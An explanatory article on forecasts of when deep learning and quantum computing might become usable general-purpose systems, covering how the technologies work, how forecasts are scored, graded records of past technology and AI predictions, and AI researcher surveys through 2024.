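# Will deep learning and quantum computing produce usable general-purpose systems by about 2041? The forecasts and their record

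## What is being forecast, and how a forecast is scored

Deep learning is machine learning that uses neural networks with many layers. Instead of writing rules for a task, engineers adjust the network's numerical weights on data until it performs well. Chatbots, image generators and coding assistants work this way. A quantum computer stores information in single atoms, ions or small electrical circuits that obey quantum physics, which allows shortcuts in some calculations that would take a conventional computer impractically long. Hundreds of millions of people already use deep learning, while quantum computers are still used mostly for research. For both, forecasters ask when, if ever, people will be able to rely on these systems for a wide range of work. The year 2041 is fifteen years from December 2026. At least for AI, published forecasts fall on both sides of that year.

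### How a neural network learns

A neural network is made of layers of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results, applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum and passes the number to the next layer. The weights start out random, so the first outputs are nonsense. Training adjusts the weights over many batches of examples. For each batch, the network makes predictions, and a formula calculates their error, called the loss. An algorithm named backpropagation then works back through the layers to find whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss. The training program moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

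For example, suppose a network has a single weight, w, and computes w times x. If w is 0.5, the input is 2 and the right answer is 3, the prediction is 1 and the squared error is 4. The slope of that error with respect to w is 2 × (1 − 3) × 2 = −8, so raising w reduces the error. A step of 0.1 times the size of the slope raises w to 1.3 and the prediction to 2.6, and the squared error drops to 0.16. Training a large language model adjusts billions of weights in this way, mainly to predict the next fragment of a text. Developers then train it further on human ratings and on problems whose answers a program can check.

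A larger network can hold more patterns but needs more examples to learn them from, and both require more computation. The resulting gains have been surprisingly regular. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND Corporation review that AI models largely drafted and humans checked, describes this regularity with scaling laws, which are power laws in which each doubling of an input such as computation brings the same fractional improvement. With an illustrative exponent of 0.05, each doubling of computation multiplies the loss by 2 to the power −0.05, or 0.966, a cut of 3.4%. Although that is a poor return for twice the computation, developers have kept scaling up, and the computation used to train the leading models has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010. Forecasters can use these laws to predict the loss, but nobody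 has a formula that turns loss into useful ability.

### Qubits, and why the speed-up is narrow

A conventional bit is either 0 or 1, while a qubit can be in a weighted combination of both. Describing n qubits takes 2 to the power n of these weights, called amplitudes, which is about a million billion numbers for 50 qubits. A quantum program is a sequence of gates, operations on one or two qubits at a time, that change the amplitudes. The machine then measures its qubits and returns a single string of n bits. The amplitudes determine the probability of each string, and the rest of the information in them is lost when the qubits are measured.

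So the programmer cannot read out a million billion answers. The program has to make the amplitudes of wrong answers cancel and those of right answers add up, and researchers know how to do that only for problems with a suitable structure. Simulating molecules and materials qualifies because they are quantum systems themselves. Factoring large numbers qualifies because the problem contains a hidden repeating pattern that a quantum program can bring out. Plain searching gains much less. A method called amplitude amplification finds something with a one-in-a-million chance in about a thousand attempts, where a conventional search needs about a million, and slow hardware can erase that advantage. In *Blueprint for DOE Quantum Supercomputing*, a plan by a team drawn mostly from US Department of Energy laboratories, Bennink, Blume-Kohout and colleagues (2026) expect useful subroutines to return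 between 10 and 1,000 bits and to run at fewer than 100,000 logical steps a second, whereas an ordinary processor runs at billions of steps a second.

The hardware also makes errors. The three leading kinds of physical qubit, the basic unit of the hardware, are trapped ions, superconducting circuits and neutral atoms. Eisert and Preskill (2025) report in *Mind the gaps* that on all three, a gate between two qubits fails less than 0.5% of the time, and close to 0.1% in the best cases. At 0.1% per gate, a run of 1,000 gates finishes without any error 37% of the time, and a run of 5,000 gates 0.7% of the time. For a million gates, the chance is practically zero. Repeating a short program many times and correcting the statistics afterwards helps, but the number of repetitions needed grows exponentially with the size of the program.

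Engineers can protect a calculation from errors by encoding each logical qubit in many physical qubits. The machine can then find and correct errors as it runs, provided the physical error rate is already low enough. A fault-tolerant quantum computer does its whole calculation on logical qubits. The designs for a large machine that Bennink and colleagues compare use 72 to 584 physical qubits for each logical one. Some logical operations, which specialists call hard, also take 100 to 1,000 elementary steps each, so a calculation with a billion hard operations may need a trillion steps.

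### Universal, general and usable

The words "universal", "general" and "usable" cause much of the confusion in this field. A quantum computer is universal if its gates can in principle make up any quantum program. Universality doesn't depend on size or accuracy, so a machine with a handful of qubits can be universal but still useless. A system is general if it handles many kinds of work, and usable if it is reliable enough for the job and worth what it costs. DARPA, the US defence research agency, has a similar standard for quantum computers called "utility scale", which means that a computer's results are worth more than the machine costs.

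A system can be usable without being general, as a pocket calculator is. Current chatbots are far more general than any earlier software, but their usability varies by task because someone often has to check the output. The quantum hardware company Quantinuum (2026) has announced a universal fault-tolerant computer by 2029, which is a claim about gates and error rates. Bennink and colleagues, who want the government to buy such machines, still expect quantum computing to be "a specialized technology" that works alongside conventional supercomputers. Nobody in the quantum hardware literature reviewed here expects a quantum computer to replace an office computer.

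Reliability also depends on the length of the job. Bennink and colleagues call a component reliable when the whole computation succeeds, so each step in a million-step calculation can fail only about once in a million times. Similarly, an AI agent that gets each of 100 steps right 99% of the time and never catches an error finishes the job 37% of the time. Agents do catch some errors, so a per-step score alone can't show how usable they are. Users' impressions are not a good guide either. Sarma and colleagues describe a randomised trial by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, in which experienced programmers were 19% slower with the coding tools of early 2025 but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. Those tools are long out of date, but the mismatch is still a good reason to distrust testimonials.

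### The milestones, and where they stood in late 2026

Quantum forecasters can measure progress by the number of operations a machine can execute. The physicist John Preskill proposed the terms for this in *Beyond NISQ* (2025). A megaquop machine can execute roughly a million quantum operations, and a gigaquop machine roughly a billion. His example of a megaquop machine has about 100 logical qubits and runs a program 10,000 layers deep, which takes about a million operations and requires an error rate of about one in a million per logical gate. The dates in the table come from a projection that Bennink and colleagues describe as "moderately optimistic", and they apply to whichever hardware is ahead at the time.

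| Regime | Operations | Typical machine | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy machine | About 5,000 | About 100 physical qubits | Exists |
| Megaquop | About a million | About 100 logical qubits | Bennink and colleagues expect one around 2028–29 |
| Gigaquop | About a billion | A hundred or more logical qubits | About 2029, by arithmetic from the same projection |
| Teraquop | About a trillion | 1,000 or more logical qubits | Early 2030s in the same projection |

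The US government's commitment falls in the second row. According to *The NISQ Trap* (2026), a hostile account of demonstrations on noisy hardware, two executive orders of June 2026 commit the Department of Energy to a fault-tolerant, scientifically relevant machine by 2028. The paper gives the department's targets as 150 to 250 logical qubits and programs of 100,000 hard gates.

In October 2026 Quantinuum reported that its 98-qubit ion machine, Helios, had stored a logical qubit with about five errors per million rounds of error checking. The comparable figure for Google's Willow chip is 772, according to Live Science's *'A new record in quantum error correction'*. Storing a logical qubit is easier than computing with it. The Vanguard USA's *Quantinuum Helios hits 99.9995% logical memory fidelity* (2026), a minor outlet's summary of other coverage, cites New Scientist as reporting that a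 simple operation between two logical qubits failed about seven times in 100,000. If that figure is right, an error occurs about once every 14,000 operations, whereas a megaquop machine needs to average about a million operations per error. The best protection also used up to 37 physical qubits per logical qubit, so Helios has room for at most two logical qubits protected this way.

Counts of logical qubits need care for the same reason. *Infleqtion 30 Logical Qubits Rely on Error Detection* (Ivezic, 2026) describes a machine with 30 logical qubits in 80 atoms. Its code can detect errors but not correct them, so operators must discard the runs with errors, and the share discarded grows as programs get longer. Performance against conventional computers is a separate measure. IBM (2026) announced in July that it and the University of Chicago had run a computation on logical circuits that was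 beyond the reach of leading simulation methods, and that there were grounds for trusting the result. This is the company's own claim, and it concerns only the difficulty of the computation. Eisert and Preskill set a higher standard for an application. It must be easy for a quantum machine and hard for any conventional one, and somebody must want the answer.

AI has no such unit, so forecasters use two sorts of milestone. The first is a measurement, such as METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, in the time a skilled human would need, that a model completes half the time. It doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and METR estimated it at nearly five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in December 2025. By May 2026, newer models had reached the end of the scale, and METR was warning in its running tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that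 its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours.

The other sort is a definition of artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Sarma and colleagues collect several. A common one asks for systems that do "most economically valuable work" at or above human level. A stricter one asks for systems that match or beat the best professionals at virtually every cognitive task. The most demanding is transformative AI, a change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, which some modellers translate into a tenfold acceleration of economic growth. The choice of definition can move a forecast by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

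Each of these definitions could also refer to any of three dates: when the ability first exists in a laboratory, when widely used products include it, and when its effects appear in wages and output. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no large effect on jobs before 2045 can both be right. American factories took two to four decades to turn electrification into sector-wide productivity gains. AI may spread faster because software is distributed over the internet, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. Yet in early 2026 Sarma and colleagues still found no clear effect of AI in aggregate economic statistics.

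### Why RSA-2048 became the standard quantum test

RSA is an encryption method whose public key contains the product of two secret prime numbers. Multiplying the primes is easy, but recovering them from the product is so slow on conventional computers that much of the internet has relied on RSA, commonly with a product 2,048 bits (617 decimal digits) long. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found a quantum algorithm that would recover the primes quickly on a large enough quantum computer. This threat did much to turn quantum computing from a curiosity into a government priority.

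Breaking an encryption key by factoring has advantages over chemistry as a forecasting target. The problem has stayed the same size for decades, so engineers can compare estimates of the machine it requires over time. Anyone can check a solution by multiplying two numbers. Better conventional programs regularly undercut claims of quantum advantage, but that is unlikely here. The consequences are also clear to people with no interest in physics. However, a government that broke a key might keep its success secret, which would make the date hard to establish, and breaking a key would not show whether the machine was useful for designing a catalyst.

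### How forecasters arrive at a date

The simplest method is an expert survey, which collects dates or probabilities from people who work in the field. They know the technology, but small changes in wording move their answers by decades, and researchers who expect success may be more likely to enter the field. In a limited set of old AI predictions, people tended to place the goal 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when they made the prediction. A forecasting contest or prediction market lets anyone enter, scores the entrants on how things turn out and pools their estimates. These pooled estimates do well on precise questions that resolve soon. Few people have a reason to commit money or attention to distant questions, and organisers must narrow a loose idea like AGI until a referee can rule on it, which tends to make the forecast date earlier.

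Trend extrapolation extends a measured curve without relying on opinions, though someone has to choose the curve and assume the trend will continue. Moore's law, the regular doubling of components on a chip, held up well partly because the industry adopted it as a timetable; Gordon Moore called it more or less self-fulfilling. For an engineering estimate, an engineer takes a definite task, such as factoring an RSA-2048 number, writes out the program and counts the qubits and hours it would need on a specified machine. Bennink and colleagues treat these counts as rough upper bounds, because better algorithms have cut them steeply over 30 years. To get a date from such a count, the forecaster must also guess how fast the hardware will grow.

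A company roadmap supplies such a guess from the people building the hardware, who know the most about it but also want to impress investors. Bennink and colleagues call any single firm's progress unpredictable, so they project only that some firm will be on schedule. Independent examiners can check a company's claims, as DARPA's programme does by reviewing quantum computing companies' designs. The need for outside audits is just as clear in AI, where Sarma and colleagues note that third-party tests often give models substantially lower scores than their developers report.

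### Scoring

Forecasts are usually reported as a median, which has two meanings. For one forecaster, the median year is the year by which she thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. For a group, the median is the middle answer, with half of the members on each side, and it can hide wide disagreement. In a 2025 panel, a quarter of the experts gave an 81% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of hard questions in mathematics, by 2040, while another quarter gave 30%.

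A conditional forecast applies only if something else is true. Suppose a forecaster gives a technology a 60% chance of arriving this century and says that, if it does, the median year is 2050. Her probability that it arrives by 2050 is half of 60%, or 30%. A newspaper that prints "experts expect it in 2050" drops the condition and implies a probability of 50%.

A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply. For example, about 70% of the events given a 70% chance should occur. Good forecasts need calibration, but it is fairly easy to achieve. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't show which days are more likely to be wet.

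The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, also rewards being definite. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. (Brier's original version adds the same square for the opposite outcome, which doubles every score.) If two forecasters give an event probabilities of 10% and 50% and it happens, the first scores (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 and the second (0.5 − 1)² = 0.25. If it does not happen, the first scores 0.01 and the second again scores 0.25.

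One event doesn't show that the first forecaster is worse. If each repeated their forecast on 100 similar questions and 10 of the events happened, the first would average 0.09 and the second 0.25. If 30 happened, both would average 0.25. The first would do worse only if more than 30 happened. The score also gives forecasters no reason to report a probability other than the one they believe. If the true chance is q, the expected score of a forecast p is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is smallest when p equals q.

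These scoring methods need an outcome, and a forecast for 2041 doesn't have one yet, so there is no 1 or 0 to subtract from the probability. Even in 2041, a forecaster who gave a single probability to the arrival of AGI will have only one data point, and the question may have no clear answer if people still disagree about the definition. In 2026, an assessor can instead score other things that bear on the forecast.

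Some shorter-range forecasts have already reached their target dates. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, ran a contest on AI benchmark scores from 2021 to 2023 in which both AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually accurate records on short-range questions) underestimated progress. Such results are evidence of forecasters' skill, but skill over one year may not carry over to fifteen. Old long-range forecasts can help us judge new ones that use the same method, though the record is patchy because many early predictions had vague targets and nobody kept track of them. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, whom Sarma and colleagues cite, reviewed 95 predictions about the arrival of AI and could not distinguish the experts' predictions from the non-experts'.

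Intermediate milestones also let readers test a long forecast early. The projection by Bennink and colleagues has one for almost every year. For 2027 they expect some machine to offer 5 to 50 logical qubits and perform 1,000 to 10,000 hard operations. They attach no probability to that range, so nobody can give it a Brier score, but by the end of 2027 anyone can check whether the best machine fell inside it.

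## Technology forecasts made since 1967, and how many came true

A few researchers have graded old forecasts for 2000 and 2020. The share they judged correct ranges from 14% to 89%, and much of that spread comes from differences in what they counted as correct.

### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American research organisation, published *The Year 2000*. The book lists one hundred technical innovations that they thought very likely before the end of the century. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) assessed how many had arrived.

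Eight judges with backgrounds in industry and universities independently rated each prediction on a five-point scale. A 1 meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, and a 2 meant a good one that had come true. A 3 meant that the innovation might still arrive, a 4 that the prediction was wrong, and a 5 that the judge couldn't imagine what the forecasters had been thinking. Albright averaged the ratings and counted a prediction as accurate if its average was 2 or lower. About 45 of the hundred predictions met this standard, including about 80% of those in computing and communication but less than about half of those in the other fields.

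The judges gave their best ratings to forecasts of cheap worldwide communication, the pervasive use of computers in business, satellite broadcasts to homes, and lasers. They gave their worst to human hibernation (two separate items), mining and excavation with nuclear explosives, and cheap missile defence. Albright's explanation is that in 1967 computing and communication already had a sustained record of rising performance and falling cost. Cheaper equipment kept that trend going by bringing in more users and more people with ideas for improving it. Forecasters in those fields could extrapolate from the trend, but there was no comparable trend for hibernation.

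Luke Muehlhauser, who was studying long-range forecasting for the foundation Open Philanthropy, accepted this grading in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (2016) and asked whether 45% was a good result. He couldn't say for certain, because nobody in 1967 had polled other experts on the same hundred items, but he could compare the result with the forecasters' own confidence. Kahn and Wiener had also listed 25 "less likely" innovations, which they described as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. That range corresponds to probabilities between 17% and 83%, so anything on the main list should have had a probability above 83%. They also wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the claims that the hundred innovations on the main list were very likely to arrive in time.

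If Kahn and Wiener gave each item a 90% chance and 45 came true, their average Brier score was 0.45, worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by saying 50% every time. People without training who say they are 90% sure of an answer to a general-knowledge question are usually right 70–80% of the time, so this would be unusually bad calibration. Muehlhauser considers a milder reading, in which Kahn and Wiener meant only that most items had a 65–90% chance. They would still have been overconfident, but less so. They also wrote that the book was not an attempt to predict any particular aspect of the future, but it's hard to read a list of very likely innovations as anything other than predictions.

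### How the grading rule sets the score

One set of military technology forecasts did much better. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) collected 81 predictions about 2020, nearly all from the 1990s, from a magazine article, a think-tank report, a book, an Army planning project and a novel. Ten senior civilian US Army scientists graded the predictions in their own fields. At least four of them graded each prediction from 0 to 1 on how far it had come true, and the average was 0.76.

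The standard for a correct forecast was fairly low. A technology counted, however rare, if a system had been through its qualifying tests, was on sale or was in experimental use in any country. Kott and Perconti also excluded statements too vague to judge. On the other hand, they removed the forecasters' caveats, so a prediction that something was possible if research went well became a flat claim that it would exist. Both men held senior posts at the US Army Research Laboratory, which had an obvious interest in long-range forecasts being useful, and they published two years before the forecasts were due.

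The score for the 81 predictions depends on the scoring rule. Averaging the marks gives 76%. A strict rule, which counts only predictions marked above 0.5 as successes, gives 73%, and a lenient rule, which also counts those marked exactly 0.5, gives 81%. One prediction said that a combat aircraft would use tilt-rotors, which swing round to change from vertical lift to forward flight. Six of the seven marks that Kott and Perconti print for it are 0.5. If that is its final mark, it adds half a point to the total used for the average, fails under the strict rule and succeeds under the lenient one. Kott and Perconti also tried counting every prediction that had pointed to an area where research had advanced and was still attracting money. This rule gave 89%, but it can count a forecast as successful even if the weapon never left the laboratory.

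Graders disagree far more when they use different methods. The futurist Ray Kurzweil has claimed that 86% of his predictions were accurate, a figure the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis repeated. It counts 115 of 147 predictions as correct and another 12 as "essentially correct" because they were off by only a year or two. A sceptical blogger graded the Wikipedia list that Diamandis had cited and put the accuracy at 7%. He gave two other well-known futurists, Michio Kaku and Patrick Dixon, 3% and 10%. Both Kurzweil's figure and the blogger's are one person's judgement, and Kurzweil was judging his own predictions. For comparison, the blogger chose more accurate forecasters from memory, which he admits may have biased the result.

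Fye and colleagues (2013), whose results Kott and Perconti summarise, counted a technology forecast as successful if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's time span before or after the predicted date. Forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded 38–39% of the time, and longer ones only 14%. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, applied the same rule to forecasts of ten years or more from 16 documents on subjects ranging from population to spaceflight. Open Philanthropy commissioned this study from the company that produced the earlier one. Analysts extracted 769 forecasts and could check 435, of which 152 had succeeded.

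| Study | Forecasts | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100, made in 1967 for 2000 | Average judge's rating of 2 or better | About 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | Technology forecasts 11 or more years ahead | Event within 30% of the forecast's length either side of the date | 14% |
| Mullins | 435 on all subjects, 10 or more years ahead | Same date rule | 35% |
| Mullins | 128 on technology, from the same set | Same date rule | 37% |
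| Kott and Perconti | 81, made mostly in the 1990s for 2020 | Average of judges' marks | 76% |

By the date rule, a forecast made in December 2026 for December 2041 would succeed if the event came between mid-2037 and mid-2046. A forecast can therefore succeed when the event comes a few years late, but it can also fail when it was true. For a 1970 forecast that a technology would exist by 2000, the window runs from 1991 to 2009. If the technology appeared in 1985, the forecast fails.

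Mullins found no decline in accuracy as forecasts looked further ahead, with success rates of 34% at ten years, 33% at 11 to 20 years and 36% beyond that. The rule also helps to explain this result, because the window grows from six years for a ten-year forecast to eighteen for a thirty-year one, giving the longest forecasts the easiest test. Even so, Mullins's long-range technology forecasts did more than twice as well as those of Fye and colleagues under the same rule. The two studies drew on different documents, and the choice of documents seems to matter at least as much as how far ahead the forecasts looked.

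Mullins is most useful for comparing forecasting methods, but that comparison is also weak because the methods were applied to different subjects. Forecasts that extended numerical trends succeeded 48% of the time, and forecasts from expert opinion 16%. However, 60 of the 61 expert forecasts came from a single RAND Corporation study of 1964, and half of the 80 trend forecasts came from a United Nations report on urban and rural populations. Population changes slowly, while RAND's panel was trying to date things like general immunisation and "high-IQ machines". The figures don't show how well the RAND experts would have predicted population, or how well a trend line would have predicted immunisation.

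Trend analysis, models and scenarios clearly beat an uninformed guess, which would succeed 21% of the time. Expert opinion succeeded 17% of the time after the removal of outliers, which was not significantly worse than guessing. Mullins also reports that every method beat guessing, but the statistical test doesn't show this for expert opinion.

### What the old records leave out

Muehlhauser had hoped that studies like these would show how far to trust forecasts of ten years or more. In a later review for Open Philanthropy, he concluded that it was difficult to learn much of value from them and advised against drawing major conclusions from the Mullins study, which the foundation had funded.

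Many of the forecasts are too vague to judge. One from 1964 was that a central data store with "wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. This came true much earlier if wide access means thousands of people than if it means billions. Another was that weather forecasts would be reliable, with no standard for how often they had to be right. Precise forecasts can also be hard to judge. A 1980 forecast was that 400 cities would have more than a million people in 2000, but the analysts found population figures only for other years and had to guess the number for 2000.

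Even when forecasts can be marked right or wrong, their success rate may be a poor measure of skill. Forecasters rarely gave probabilities, so a 45% success rate could come from someone who was sure of everything or from someone who was rightly unsure. Forecasters can also score well by choosing easy questions, and graders seldom have results from a simple method to compare with theirs. Forecasters also had little incentive to be accurate, since as far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody connected with the most prominent long-range exercises ever went back to check them. Forecasters weren't randomly assigned to methods, so the cause of any difference in accuracy is unclear. The psychologist Philip Tetlock's experiments on political and economic forecasting avoid most of these problems, but the results he published in 2005 mostly cover forecasts up to about five years ahead.

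Kott and Perconti also note that they scored only the predictions forecasters made and did not count developments that forecasters missed, which they consider possibly a more serious problem than the graders' subjectivity. A forecaster who correctly predicts ten modest improvements but fails to mention the invention that transforms the field gets full marks. This matters a good deal for AI, where the approach that now dominates was a minority interest for decades.

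### Predictions of human-level AI

Many predictions about AI have come with dates, and some of the early ones were very confident. The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth College workshop that gave the field its name suggested that a carefully chosen group could, in a single summer, make a significant advance on at least one of several problems, such as getting machines to use language or improve themselves. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) treats the proposal as one of five famous cases. Alan Turing wrote in 1950 that by 2000 a machine would pass his conversation test about 30% of the time. In 1965 Herbert Simon expected machines to be able to do any work a man could do within twenty years.

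The field as a whole was more cautious than these well-known forecasts. Donald Michie surveyed 67 researchers in AI and computer science in 1972, and their median estimate was that human-level AI would take fifty years, until 2022, according to AI Impacts, a research group that collects evidence on AI forecasts. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, but it could not do everything a person can. The median was therefore too early by any strict definition, though by far less than Simon's date.

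In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) tried to test the folklore about AI predictions on a database of 257, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each date to a single year, for example by taking the midpoint of a range. Predictions were often fifty years apart. Of the 62 predictions they labelled as expert, 21 (34%) placed human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 (39%) labelled as non-expert. The 15 predictions that had already failed followed a similar pattern.

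The finding that experts and non-experts made similar forecasts, which Sarma and colleagues cite, came from a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data had no column for expertise. The column that Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used recorded how each forecaster arrived at the date, and one of its labels was "expert authority". An AI researcher who gave reasons would therefore be counted as a non-expert, and a non-expert who relied on a researcher's opinion could be counted as an expert. Five people, including Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, were counted in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agree that it was a mistake.

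Armstrong then sorted the predictions again by the forecasters' actual line of work. Among people working on general AI, 54% of predictions were for 10 to 25 years ahead. The share was 47% for futurists, 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for everyone else. Half of the predictions in the "everyone else" group were for more than 75 years ahead, against 8% for the general-AI researchers. The groups are small, but their predictions differ. Neither way of sorting the predictions shows which group was more accurate. Human-level AI had not arrived, so every prediction that had come due had failed, and predictions that were too late could not yet be proved wrong.

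### Fifteen years as a warning sign

Many people suspect that researchers predict AI in fifteen or twenty years because such a date earns them credit for working on something that will soon matter, and they will probably have moved on before anyone can check. Armstrong and Sotala thought their data weakly supported this idea. They found little support for a rival theory, that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the end of the forecaster's expected life.

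If forecasters were aiming at a fixed date, the average time to the predicted date should shrink by about a year every year. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a cleaned version of the same database with 65 predictions, shows almost no such trend. Predictions from before 2000 look about as far ahead as later ones. However, forecasters made most of them within twenty years of one another, so a trend would be hard to see. The one clear shift is that the earliest predictions were shorter. All six from before 1980 placed AI nearer than the overall median of 30 years ahead, which would happen by chance about once in 64 times.

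The cluster is also smaller than its reputation suggests. After Armstrong's correction, 36% of all the predictions fell 10 to 25 years ahead and 22% fell more than 75 years ahead. Some of the cluster probably arises because people with exciting views are keener to publish them. Consistent with this, AI Impacts found that surveys of similar people gave dates roughly a decade later than these public statements.

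A forecast's distance in years is weak evidence against it on its own. A better test is whether the same forecaster's date moves. Kurzweil has held to 2029 for a computer that passes Turing's test, and readers will soon be able to check him. A forecaster who put general AI fifteen years away in 2011 and puts it fifteen years away now has either learned nothing from the progress since or changed the definition. There is also less reason to suspect forecasters of choosing a comfortable distance when someone else fixes the year and asks for a probability, as some modern surveys of AI researchers do.

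### Forecasts about information and forecasts about hardware

The military forecasts show the same gap that Albright found between computing and other fields. Kott and Perconti divided their 81 predictions into 38 "informational" ones, about sensors, command systems and cyber warfare, and 43 "physical" ones, about weapons, armour and vehicles. The informational group averaged 0.87 and the physical group 0.65. Sensing scored highest, at 0.95, and weapons fired at visible targets lowest, at 0.50. Of the informational predictions, 36 of 38 were at least half true, compared with 30 of 43 physical ones. If the two groups were equally predictable, a gap that large would arise by chance less than once in 200 times.

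Contradictory predictions in the physical group inflate this gap slightly, because Kott and Perconti pooled predictions from several writers. One expected an electromagnetic gun on an aircraft by 2020, and another expected no such guns on ground or air platforms. Two predictions about laser weapons conflict in a similar way. At most one prediction in each pair could come true in full, but dropping both pairs, assuming one of each was right, would raise the physical pass rate only from 70% to 72%. The categories also overlap, since a gun that finds its own target counts as physical although much of the difficulty lies in software. Still, two studies with different judges, subjects and decades found a gap in the same direction.

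Deep learning appears to be on the favourable side of this divide, because it improves with computing power. In an earlier study of AI timelines, Muehlhauser argued that capabilities are probably easier to forecast than particular technical solutions, because the economic incentive is to achieve the capability by whatever means. His example is the amount of computation a given sum buys, since buyers don't care which chip design provides it.

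Forecasting a date for general-purpose AI requires predicting more than computation. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish between progress that comes from "grind", meaning a lot of work and money, and progress that needs new insights. People are fairly good at predicting grind, with Moore's law as the extreme case, and poor at predicting insights. They object that many forecasters assume AI will arrive once computers match some property of the brain, without showing that no new ideas are required. The success of scaling since they wrote has considerably strengthened the case for grind, but the old computing forecasts are still a poor guide to general-purpose AI. Kahn and Wiener did well on business computers and satellite broadcasts. RAND's panel, which forecast high-IQ machines by 2000, was predicting something much closer to general-purpose AI, and it did badly overall.

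Quantum computing processes information, but most of its obstacles are physical. Engineers have to build, isolate and control large numbers of fragile qubits, so it is more like the weapons and vehicles in Kott and Perconti's study than the command systems. It also lacks the cost loop that Albright describes, because quantum computers so far have no mass market to pay for the next generation. That counts against forecasts that assume quantum hardware will improve the way chips did.

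Quantum forecasters have one advantage over AI forecasters because they know roughly what needs to be built, while nobody knows what components general intelligence requires. Much of the remaining work in quantum computing is what Armstrong and Sotala call "grind", provided that error correction keeps working as machines grow.

Under Kott and Perconti's rule, a technology has arrived once somebody offers it for sale or uses it experimentally. Quantum computers passed that test years ago but are still short of DARPA's utility scale, so the score of 0.65 for physical technologies is also not a 65% chance that a useful quantum computer will exist by 2041.

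## Surveys and contests on AI progress, 2016 to 2026

The old predictions of human-level AI were scattered statements, worded differently, from people who chose to speak up. Better evidence has built up since 2016. AI Impacts has asked large groups of AI researchers nearly the same questions four times, and other organisers have run contests to forecast AI test scores, which are settled within a few years. The researchers' date for human-level machines has moved nearer in each round of the survey, and forecasters in the contests have mostly underestimated progress. These results are weaker evidence than they seem that the researchers' dates are still too late.

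### Four rounds of the same survey

Katja Grace has led all four rounds of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI. She and her colleagues ask people who have recently published at leading machine-learning conferences when machines will reach various milestones. The main one is high-level machine intelligence, which AI Impacts defines as AI that can, unaided, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents are told to ignore anything for which being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to assume that science continues without major disruption. They are also told to "Think feasibility, not adoption", so their dates are for when such machines could exist.

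| Answers collected | Replies | Response rate | Even odds for every task | Even odds for every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2130s |
| Summer 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 2,052 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

The organisers published the December 2024 results in September 2026, when the answers were 21 months old. Portfolio, a Hungarian business news site, reported in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) that the organisers sent 19,874 invitations and analysed 1,580 of the replies after excluding people they had invited by mistake.

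To get one date from the answers, the organisers fit a smooth probability curve to each person's replies and average the curves. The "median" is the year in which the averaged curve reaches 50%. This differs from both a single forecaster's median and the middle answer of a group. If half of the respondents gave a 90% chance by 2042 and the other half gave 10%, the average would be 50%, and the organisers would report 2042 although nobody gave a 50% chance. The averaged curve also includes earlier years. In the 2023 round, the averaged chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2027 was 10%, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, 2024).

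The forecast date barely moved between 2016 and 2022, then jumped by about twelve years in a single round. (The 2022 date appears as 2059 or 2060, depending on rounding. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* gives 36.6 years from that summer.) ChatGPT came out between the two rounds and is the obvious explanation. In 2023 the organisers also invited authors from six publication venues instead of two, so a change in who answered could explain some of the jump. It probably doesn't explain all of it, since the date moved another five years in the next round, which used the same venues.

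*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang et al., 2022) surveyed machine-learning researchers in late 2019 and resurveyed some of the people who had answered in 2016. The researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that by 2060 machines would be able to do "every or almost every" task that people can currently do. This definition was looser than the one used in 2016, yet the forecasts had hardly changed after three years of progress that included the first large language models.

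Each year without human-level AI rules out some of the early dates, so a forecaster who learned nothing else would have to move her median slightly later. Researchers who moved their median from 2059 to 2042 in two and a half years were therefore reacting to something they had not expected.

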